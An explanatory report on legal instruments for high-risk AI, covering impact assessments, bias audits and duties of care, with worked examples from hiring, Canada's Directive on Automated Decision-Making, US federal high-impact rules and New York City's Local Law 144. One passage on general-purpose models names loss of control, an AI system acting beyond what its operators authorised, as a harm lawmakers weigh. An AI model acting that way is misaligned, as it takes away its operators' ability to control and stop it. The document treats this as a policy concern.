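# Impact assessments and testing duties for high-risk AI systems, and what they can and cannot detect

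## What impact assessments, testing duties and duties of care are

Impact assessments, testing duties and duties of care are legal instruments that governments use to control AI systems involved in consequential decisions, which are decisions with a large effect on a person's life, such as those about hiring, credit, housing, benefits, health care or immigration status. Laws usually single out these systems by their use, not their technology, and attach extra duties to them. The systems are commonly called "high-risk", or "high-impact" in US federal rules. The duties fall on the provider (the organisation that builds or sells the system), the deployer (the organisation that uses it on people), or both.

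An impact assessment is an organisation's written study of whom a system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. It is usually written before the system is used. A testing duty is a legal requirement to measure how the system behaves. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a court or regulator decides from the organisation's conduct whether it took them. Statutes often combine these instruments, and the labels are loose. Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that people use "audit" to mean best-practice checklists, tests of inputs against outputs, and long examinations by financial regulators.

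### One hiring tool under each instrument

Selbst uses the example of software that sorts job applications to show how much judgement goes into such a tool. Software cannot directly predict who will be a good employee, so the provider must choose a measurable target instead, such as sales figures, length of service or performance review scores. Several possible targets are defensible, but they produce different results for different demographic groups. The training data can skew the results further if past staff do not resemble present applicants, or if the managers who scored their performance were biased.

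For an impact assessment, someone at the provider or the employer writes all this down, which they can do without having run the tool. They might write that the tool predicts length of service, that the provider trained it on ten years of staff records, that it could disadvantage people who left earlier jobs to care for relatives, and that a recruiter will review every rejection.

A testing duty requires someone to run the system on real or trial applications and count the results. In hiring, the usual form is a bias audit, a statistical comparison of how a tool treats different demographic groups. An audit may reveal a gap that no one predicted on paper, but it covers only the groups and outcomes that the testers chose to count.

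A duty of care may require no particular form or number. The employer instead has to show that it behaved reasonably if a rejected applicant later sues or a regulator investigates. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against discrimination at work, does not use the language of care, but Selbst argues that in practice liability under it depends on fault. An applicant can begin by showing that the hiring tool disadvantages a protected group. The next questions are whether the tool serves a business necessity and whether the employer had a less discriminatory alternative. If the tool discriminates less than the interviews it replaced, and the only alternative was no tool, the employer will probably win. If someone could have built a fairer tool, the case depends on whether the employer was at fault for failing to build or buy it.

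To settle that, a judge or jury would want to know why the provider chose length of service as the target, whether it tried other targets, which data sets it could have used and what they cost, and whether the employer looked at competing products. When Selbst wrote, US regulation gave employers no incentive to record the answers. An impact assessment would create that record, and this is his main reason for thinking discrimination law needs one.

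Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum have black-box access, meaning that they can feed a system inputs of their own choosing and observe the outputs without seeing inside. This evidence is clearly about the system itself, and auditors can gather it before anyone uses the system on real people. But Cen and Alur concede that it cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed best practice, and a court applying a duty of care has to judge the developers' conduct.

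### Counting who gets through

Suppose the tool flags some applicants as unsuitable and passes the rest to an interview. Two hundred people from two groups apply, and half of each group could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Passed to interview | 60 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Suitable applicants flagged as unsuitable (false positives) | 12 | 16 |
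| False positives as a share of suitable applicants | 20% | 40% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects, which is 50% for group A (60 of 120) and 35% for group B (28 of 80). The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, so group B's is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out for race, sex and ethnic groups, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not by itself establish that the employer broke the law.

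The rule is much older than hiring software. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces Title VII, adopted it with other federal agencies on 25 August 1978 as part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* later clarified. A parallel copy of the guidelines was still in another title of the federal code in June 2026. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection tools that use AI.

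A false positive is a person whom a system wrongly flags, here a suitable applicant whom the tool rejects. The impact ratio can improve without any reduction in false positives. To raise the ratio to 0.80, the four-fifths threshold, the employer would need to interview 32 people from group B instead of 28. It could do this by inviting four people whom the tool had correctly flagged as unsuitable, while the same sixteen suitable applicants stayed rejected.

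Employers usually can't measure a hiring system's errors directly, because they seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The bottom half of the table depends on that information. A benefits office that investigates the people its system flags is better able to measure errors. Selection rates require only a headcount by group, which probably explains much of their appeal to lawmakers.

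Small headcounts are misleading. With a tenth of the applicants, the tool might pass 6 of 12 people in group A and 3 of 8 in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.75. One more success in group B would raise the ratio to 1.00. Cen and Alur address this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that the tool treats both groups alike, and anyone disputing it bears the burden of proof. A threshold then sets how often the audit will raise a false alarm about a fair tool. A threshold that allows fewer false alarms also lets more unfair tools through. For the full table above, if the tool really treated the groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide roughly four times in a hundred. Deciding whether that is rare enough to act on requires a judgment about whether it is worse to flag a fair tool or miss an unfair one.

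### From environmental statements to algorithms

Requiring organisations to describe possible harm before they act comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the findings in an environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and answers them in the final version. Selbst notes that private developers have been writing these statements for as long as government has, because courts applied the Act to any project that needs federal money or a federal permit.

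Congress gave the Act ambitious environmental goals, but in 1980 the Supreme Court treated its requirements as procedural. An agency may therefore go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage. Selbst warns that the same could happen with AI. In American legal culture, he argues, an impact assessment is now understood as a process to complete, and a statute that tried to attach substantive goals to one might also be treated as procedural.

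The EU extended the method to personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. The GDPR requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing. In it, the organisation describes the processing and its purpose, the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the measures it will take to address those risks.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, adapted these models for public agencies that buy automated decision systems. Their proposal came from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. An agency would assess its existing and planned systems for unfairness and bias, arrange for outside researchers to examine them over time, tell the public which systems it has and plans to acquire, and invite comments. Government would also give affected people a way to challenge an inadequate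 assessment or a harmful use. Reisman and colleagues thought the GDPR version was too closed because organisations do not share those assessments with the public and the procedure does not include review by outside researchers.

A central part of the proposal was that the agency would publish its assessment before committing to a system, while officials could still renegotiate the contract or walk away. Reisman and colleagues wanted this to apply however the agency acquired the software. They were thinking of New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave the police its platform free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After the public learned of the platform, the mayor's office declined to renew the agreement.

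Governments have since adopted parts of the idea in forms such as Canada's scored questionnaire for federal agencies and the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act.

### What an "impact" stands for

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, doubt that such documents describe harm at all. They argue that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm that the parties to an assessment agree on because they can measure it and act on it. For example, environmental assessors estimate how much more of a pollutant a river would contain if a plant were built. The people downstream experience illness, spoiled crops and the loss of a place to swim. Chemists, doctors and psychologists can trace how the pollutant leads to these harms if asked, but whoever designs the assessment decides which experts to ask and how far to trace the effects.

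The impact ratio is a similar stand-in, which compares two groups' chances of an interview. It does not measure what a rejected applicant suffers (perhaps months without wages, or a worse job) or what happens to people in groups the auditor did not count. Metcalf and colleagues add that those who suffer most tend to have the least influence over what an assessment covers.

Their starkest example is a study of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which Facebook commissioned in 2018 from the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility. Critics had accused the company of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the accepted method and listed effects on abstract rights. Under the right to security, for example, they noted that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incite violence. They did not mention the refugee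 crisis in the report, and they used the word genocide twice, both times in connection with steps Facebook had taken or could take. Facebook also decided which findings to act on.

The case is limited evidence about AI law. The study was voluntary, came after the violence, and covered a social media platform's conduct in a whole country, so it only loosely resembles a mandatory assessment of a hiring tool. Metcalf and colleagues also credit the study, along with public pressure, with Facebook's removal of accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including that of its commander-in-chief. The point about stand-ins still holds, because it applies to any assessment in which the assessed organisation chooses what to measure.

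### Compliance on paper, and the case for writing it down anyway

Even a well-chosen standard depends on someone applying it in good faith, and Selbst gives several reasons to expect that companies won't. Regulators lack the knowledge to assess a complicated system without the firm that built it, so any law requiring such an assessment leaves the firm with discretion. The firm's staff then translate legal aims into terms the business already uses. For example, they treat discrimination as a litigation risk and require a business case for any measure that costs money.

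Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to civil rights law. Vague legal requirements led them to set up diversity offices, complaint procedures and training. Many of these structures did little about discrimination, yet judges came to accept their existence as evidence of compliance. Selbst expects the same of AI assessments, whose requirements must be somewhat vague to suit many kinds of system. Hiring outside assessors may not help much, since they depend on the firms they assess for future contracts. His evidence comes largely from employment, privacy and environmental practice, because few mandatory AI assessments existed, but the mechanism does not seem specific to those fields.

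The wording of the form also affects how much an assessment reveals. If a questionnaire asks only whether the system uses data from several sources, a "no" conveys almost nothing, because there may be only one data set or the others may have been too expensive. Selbst would have the provider list its sources, say why it chose them and explain what effects it expects. Fixed questions also leave the system's purpose unexamined. As an example, Selbst cites a satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin in which an algorithm that chooses which old people to turn into food slurry passes tests of fairness, accountability and transparency.

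The reply to these criticisms is that an assessment happens early, when a system is easier to change. If a colleague objects before a hiring tool is trained that using length of service as its target will penalise people with caring duties, the provider can choose another target after a meeting. Two years later, the same change means retraining the model and reopening contracts, and some applicants have already missed out on jobs. Environmental law offers some support for this argument. Reisman and colleagues report that impact statements have not solved environmental degradation, but that observers credit them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. That is a judgement about institutional culture, and a count of the projects that agencies changed would make it more persuasive.

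The evidence that measurement changes products is firmer. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project showed that commercial facial recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned faces, and most of all on darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared the systems in the original study with others it had left out and found significantly less bias in those originally studied, as Metcalf and colleagues recount. But outsiders ran these tests on products already on sale, and publicity was the only sanction. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a private document a company writes about itself would have the same effect.

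Selbst takes a position in between. In the published article, he thinks that assessments will improve design only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". The records are still worth having, because regulators can learn from them even when a firm cooperates only partly. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about firms. Because legislators were reluctant to act, she proposed that companies adopt impact statements and codes of conduct, along with protection for whistleblowers. That protection seems wise, because employees who know that a firm's impact statement is hollow can act as a check on it.

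### Five questions for every case

Metcalf and colleagues take their list of what accountability requires from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone who gives an account, a forum that can judge it and demand changes, a structured relationship between the two, criteria for the account, and consequences. For a law on AI systems, these requirements translate into five practical questions.

1. Which systems does the law cover, and who decides whether a given system is one of them?
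2. Which harm does it name?
3. How does anyone measure that harm, and on what data?
4. Who checks the result?
5. What follows from a bad one?

The GDPR backs its impact assessment with large fines but leaves much of the judgement to the organisation being regulated. An assessment is required for high-risk processing, and the organisation makes the first judgement about whether its own processing qualifies. The assessment covers any risk to people's rights and freedoms and takes the form of a written description, with no required statistic. The organisation usually does the work itself and must consult the data protection authority if it finds a high risk. According to Cen and Alur, fines run up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and up to twice that for severe violations.

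All of this assumes a system with a known job. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. It can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. The harms that concern lawmakers here include misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and loss of control, where an AI system causes harm by acting outside what its operators authorised and could stop. Unlike unfair rejection, neither harm involves a pool of applicants whose selection rates an auditor could compare, so the third question, about measure and data, needs a different answer for these models.

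## Governments that classify and assess their own systems

Like the GDPR, Canadian and US rules on the government's own use of AI leave the first judgement about risk to the organisation being regulated. A Canadian department fills in a questionnaire that gives its system a risk level, and a US agency decides whether to label its system "high-impact". Through these classifications, the department or agency largely determines which duties apply to its system.

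Canada's rules are the older and more detailed of the two. They come from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which directs federal departments on data, information technology and privacy. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments must follow it for systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It is an administrative policy that binds officials, not a statute passed by Parliament.

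### Which Canadian systems count

The Directive covers technology that makes or assists an administrative decision, which is an official's decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The technology does not have to be AI. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

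- A federal department uses it.
- The department developed, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020.
- It plays some part in an administrative decision.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It affects real people, even if only in a pilot.

The rules apply to a system even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid them by adding that step.

The condition about judgement is the hardest to apply. The Directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it has derived itself, but not a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age. Whether the Directive applies can also depend on what a product is used for. It applies when the product summarises a client's information for an officer who is deciding on eligibility, but not when the same product summarises an unclassified news article for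 colleagues.

Each department applies these conditions to its own systems and consults its own lawyers if it is unsure whether a decision is administrative. About 97 federal institutions must do this. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it, and this is a large gap given how many people deal with the agency. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as much of the Directive as they safely can.

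### From answers to a percentage

Once a department accepts that a system is covered, it completes the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department has taken to manage it. Officials answer the questions at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they check that the answers still describe the system they built. They publish the second set of results on the government's open data website.

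Each answer earns points. The risk points add up to a raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, whom the programme serves) | 10 | 22 |
| System (what it does, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (what kind of decision it supports) | 1 | 8 |
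| Impact (rights, health, income, how reversible the decision is) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, security classification, source) | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

Data can contribute slightly more points than impact, so a system that handles a lot of sensitive information could score higher than a more harmful system that handles less.

The mitigation answers are scored separately, out of 77 points, with 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, data checks and privacy safeguards. The tool takes 15% off a department's raw impact score only if the department earns at least 80% of these points. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the maximum raw impact score and assigns one of four levels.

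In a hypothetical example, a department wants software to sort disability benefit claims, approving the simple ones and recommending a decision on the rest. Its officials score 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 30 for impact and 28 for data, for a total of 92.

| | Mitigation points | Adjusted score | Percentage of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
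| Weaker safeguards | 61 of 77 (79%) | 92 | 54% | III, high impact |
| Slightly stronger safeguards | 62 of 77 (81%) | 78.2 | 46% | II, moderate impact |

One mitigation point moves the system down a level, even though the claimants are the same people and a wrongly refused claim harms them just as much. The reduction can change the level only of systems not far above a boundary. Systems with raw scores from 51% to about 59% can drop from Level III to Level II, and those with scores from 76% to about 88% can drop from Level IV to Level III. A system with the maximum raw score would stay at Level IV regardless of its safeguards.

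There is a reasonable case for the reduction, since it rewards a department for planning safeguards early. But the department is reporting on its own safeguards, and the level is supposed to indicate how much is at stake for the people affected. The tool does separate safeguards from stakes once a system has its level, because carrying out the measures the Directive prescribes for that level does not lower it. Only a new assessment with updated information can lower it.

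The rule for missing information is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose the department in the example bought its software from a company and cannot answer risk questions worth eight of its 92 points. Its raw score falls to 84, or just under 50%, and the system drops to Level II even without mitigation credit. A department that investigated those questions would end up with more duties than one that left them alone. Assigning the highest score to unknown answers would reverse that incentive. Departments must be ready to produce documents that support their answers, but only on request.

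### What each level requires

The table shows the main duties in the Directive as amended in 2023. The numbers of reviewers come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
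| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus a published description of the system and its training data | As Level III |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The government amended the Directive again on 24 June 2025. The draft it put out for comment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed extending the public notice requirement to Level I systems and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at Levels I and II. It kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV.

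For the benefits software, the main difference between Levels II and III is who must be involved. At Level III, an officer must make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head must approve the system. At Level II, the software may refuse a claim by itself. Losing the officer's review may matter less than it seems, though, because an officer who approves nearly every recommendation adds little protection. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a Secretariat staff report, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective.

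Some duties apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and monitor the system's outcomes. Before launch, they must also develop processes for testing the data and the underlying model for unintended bias. In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does not prescribe a statistic or pass mark comparable to the impact ratio or the four-fifths rule, so each department chooses which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept.

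### Who checks the answers

The expert reviewers are the main outside check on a department's scoring. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, their first task is to compare the questionnaire answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. A competent reviewer would probably notice that the benefits department had answered "unknown" to questions its supplier could have answered.

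But the department chooses the reviewers. It may also pay them, even though the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest, and it has to vet and manage such conflicts itself. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they assess the documents and don't necessarily reproduce the results, so they might read a report of a bias test without running one. The department can then publish a summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer, instead of the full review.

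The larger gap is that no reviewer checks a department's most lenient decisions, which are to score a system at Level I or to treat it as outside the Directive. Someone could discover an undeserved Level I score by reading the published assessment, but a system wrongly treated as outside the Directive may have no assessment.

The formal consequences of breaking the rules range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action under the Directive.

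### What departments have published

By the time of that third review, departments had published five assessments. Bitar and colleagues suggest the number was low because the Directive applied only to newer systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about the rules. They expected it to rise. Kaye counted 22 assessments in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, published by the World Privacy Forum in August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department.

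The figure of 22 is hard to judge without knowing how many systems the Directive covers. About 97 institutions are subject to it, but some may have no covered systems and others may have many. A public register of automated decision systems would provide the total. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat records that people consulted on the third review asked for such a register, and for assessments that were better and easier to find.

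The assessments also vary in quality, as Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials responsible for the questionnaire, acknowledged to Kaye. Information technology staff had often completed the early ones, and he thought people without a background in law or social impacts might be poorly equipped to do so. He and his colleague Dawn Hall said quality had improved, especially where departments brought in legal and subject specialists. Departments do not have to work with his team, but he believes the assessments are more robust when they do. These are the views of people who run the process, and a systematic comparison of the published assessments would be stronger evidence.

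The best evidence that publishing assessments helps anyone comes from William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia. The immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about the systems that affect his clients. In March 2024 he looked at the assessment of a tool that sorts applications to Canada's international youth work programme. The department had attached its Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the tool might affect people of different sexes, ages and backgrounds. Tao and his colleagues had requested such documents before, with little success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

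A lawyer can use those facts, perhaps to ask why a client's application went to a slower queue. Tao got them from the attached analysis, and would have learned much less from a score or level. He had criticized the assessment process and hoped the department would release more.

### What Canada's own reviews found

The Secretariat has been fairly open about defects in its rules. Bitar and colleagues found that the original Directive left out the government's internal services, so it did not protect federal employees or people applying for federal jobs, even after reports that departments were using AI in hiring. The Directive required tests for bias in the data but not in the model. It promised people a "meaningful explanation" without defining one. Departments had to arrange expert reviews but did not have to publish anything about them, and it was unclear when they had to release the assessment.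 Amendments in April 2023 addressed most of these points.

The next review focused on whether departments were complying. In the consultation material for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication and send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the requirements. The Secretariat would then publish an annual digest. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct the system. The records could matter more than extra questions on the form, because they would provide evidence of harm from systems in use.

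Officials also proposed to close a loophole in the expert review requirement that let a department comply by publishing its system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Secretariat reasoned that a journal's reviewers were unlikely to address the technical and ethical issues that reviews under the Directive are meant to cover.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and improved testing and monitoring. The questionnaire also grew from 85 questions in late 2024 to 106 in the current version, though more questions do not necessarily mean more measurement. One question in the 2024 proposals was whether the department had assessed, or would assess, how well the system performs for people of different ages, races and other characteristics. A "yes" shows that a test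 has been done or is planned, but not how well the system performed.

### The American deadline

The US government uses a single category, "high-impact", rather than a score or a series of levels. Under Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025, an agency that uses AI in a high-impact way must follow a set of minimum practices or stop using the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

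The required practices combine the instruments described in the previous section. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists software that helps review colonoscopy results among its high-impact uses. For such a system, the department has to test the software, complete an impact assessment, monitor for harmful effects, and train the staff who work with it. The department must also provide fail-safes that limit the damage if the software goes wrong, a consistent way for people to appeal, and a way for users to give feedback.

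Many of these requirements predate the current administration. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, points out that agencies had been working on similar practices since a March 2024 Biden administration memorandum.

The trade publication FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline and compared their replies with their AI inventories, the public lists of their AI uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results.

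| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 in use | Filled in all nine compliance fields for them; took four others out of use or back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | 1 | Said it complied and had paused or ended anything that did not |
| NASA | 1 | Said safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
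| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; no information on appeals for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 in use | Had not met every requirement; removed the label from a records system |
| Energy | Removed the label from both systems in use | Did not respond |
| General Services Administration | No risk labels in its inventory | Said it had not had to end any use |
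| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | No practices to apply |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory | Did not respond |

The rule that non-compliant uses must stop seems to have had some effect. Labor and NASA reported withdrawing systems that fell short, and Veterans Affairs withdrew four. How the rule was enforced elsewhere is less clear. The Environmental Protection Agency was still using a system that did not meet the requirements, and its spokesperson said the agency was working to confirm the status of its systems and take corrective action.

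Homeland Security's absence is the most worrying because its high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and confirm their identity by searching a biometric database. A mistaken match could have serious consequences for the person photographed. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse it from a deadline it had known about.

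Agencies can also waive a required practice for a particular system if the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The clearest case was at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from earlier work. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. However, the inventory classed the tool as not high-impact, and such tools need no waiver. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they will be worth watching.

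All of this evidence is about paperwork. FedScoop could tell whether an agency had filled in a field for testing, but not whether the test was good or what the results were. The survey also dates from just after the deadline, so some of the late agencies may have caught up since.

### Is the label the weakest point?

The Energy Department's two relabelled systems were Microsoft products at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an AI assistant that works inside ordinary office software, and Copilot Studio lets an organisation build its own assistants. The department listed both as high-impact in its earlier inventory but no longer did in April 2026, and the minimum practices stopped applying to them. The Environmental Protection Agency also removed the high-impact label from an AI records management system.

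These cases support the argument that an agency that finds its duties inconvenient can avoid them all by removing the label, because every other duty depends on it. An agency that skips its impact assessment leaves an empty field in a public inventory, where a reporter may notice it, but an agency that removes the label no longer has to fill in the field. The timing also looks bad, since the changes appeared just as the duties became binding. Other jurisdictions have the same problem. The EU allows providers to judge that some systems on its high-risk list are not high-risk, and New York City employers decide whether their own hiring tools are covered.

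The original labels may instead have been wrong. A scientist who asks Copilot to tidy up an email is not making a consequential decision about anyone. Requiring an appeals process for that would waste effort and might teach staff to treat the practices as a formality. A deadline is also a natural time for an agency to recheck labels it applied hastily a year earlier. If so, the Energy Department corrected a mistake, and records management at the Environmental Protection Agency may be a similar case.

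This reply is plausible for Copilot, but it depends on how people at Oak Ridge use it. Canada's distinction between summarizing news and summarizing a client's information is useful here. A Canadian department would have to assess Copilot if managers used it to compare job applicants, but not if they used it only to draft memos. "Copilot for Microsoft 365" is a product name, so it is hard to say whether either label is correct until someone lists the uses. The Energy Department could have settled the matter in a few sentences, but it did not answer FedScoop's questions.

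Other failures give a second reason to doubt that labels are the main weakness. FedScoop found three systems that had lost the label, compared with five large departments that had published no update at all. In two other cases, the system was correctly labelled and the failure came later. The public could not tell whether Homeland Security had met the requirements for Mobile Fortify, and a NASA spokesperson's assurance about the agency's system did not match its inventory.

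Still, a wrong label is usually harder to see than a missed deadline. FedScoop could identify the three changes only because the agencies had previously published a different answer. If an agency never labels a system high-impact, there is no change to find. Of the roughly 95 high-impact uses that FedScoop counts at agencies with updated inventories, 90 belong to Veterans Affairs. That may be because it runs hospitals, where a faulty system can injure someone, or because its officials apply the label more readily than officials elsewhere. Readers cannot distinguish between these explanations from the inventories, because each agency applies the label itself.

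Self-classification therefore seems to be the hardest weakness to detect, though it did not leave the most systems unaccounted for in April 2026. Reducing it would take fairly little effort. An agency could publish a short reason, including the system's actual uses, whenever it decides that a system is not high-impact, and an outside body could check a sample of those decisions. Canada already has part of this, because anyone can read a department's published answers and question its score, but only after the department has accepted that the system is covered.

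## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires private employers to hire an outside auditor to measure how a hiring tool treats different groups, and to publish the figures, whereas Canadian and US federal officials mostly assess their own systems in writing. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Researchers and state auditors have since studied the law closely, so there is unusually good evidence about how it has worked.

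### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help decide whom to hire or promote. The job must be in the city at least part of the time or, if it is fully remote, belong to an office there. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the department's rules limit that phrase to three situations:

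- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers lease the same tool for scoring CVs and have the same applicants. The first employer needs an audit because it counts the score for 40% of its decision, and experience and a written test for 30% each. The second gives all three equal weight, so it doesn't need one. Wright and colleagues point out that whether the law protects an applicant therefore depends on how the employer describes its internal procedures. Probably few recruiters use written percentages, which leaves an employer plenty of room to call the score one factor among several.

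The duty falls on the deployer, although most employers lease these tools from the companies that train and maintain them. A city can regulate employers within its borders but has little power over software companies elsewhere. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023), a law firm's summary of the department's guidance, explains that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit took place.

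### What the employer has to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. If the tool passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the whole sample's median. The auditor reports these rates and the resulting impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

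The employer then posts a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary must include the date the employer first used the tool, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, ten business days in advance according to *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on verifying the claims of AI agents. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. A candidate can ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, as disability law may.

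New York City's penalty schedule sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. They add that the law is unclear about whether each system, applicant or job posting also counts as a separate violation.

These fines are for failing to audit, publish or give notice, and the audit itself has no pass mark. If a tool selects Black applicants at a third of the rate of white applicants, the employer complies by publishing a ratio of 0.33 and can keep using the tool. The department's guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance On Law*, confirms that an employer need not act on an audit's findings. Other discrimination laws still apply, but other bodies enforce them, including the EEOC and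 the city's Commission on Human Rights.

### What 116 audits contained

*Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), is the fullest study of the results. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits, because the city keeps no public register and employers post them in many different places. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. By early November 2024 the team had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or job types. The team found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry survey had found that over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap is very large, though the comparison overstates the shortfall because plenty of tracking software would not meet the city's definition.

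In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each set of comparisons separately and found that 23% of the sets included a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The others had no clear pattern.

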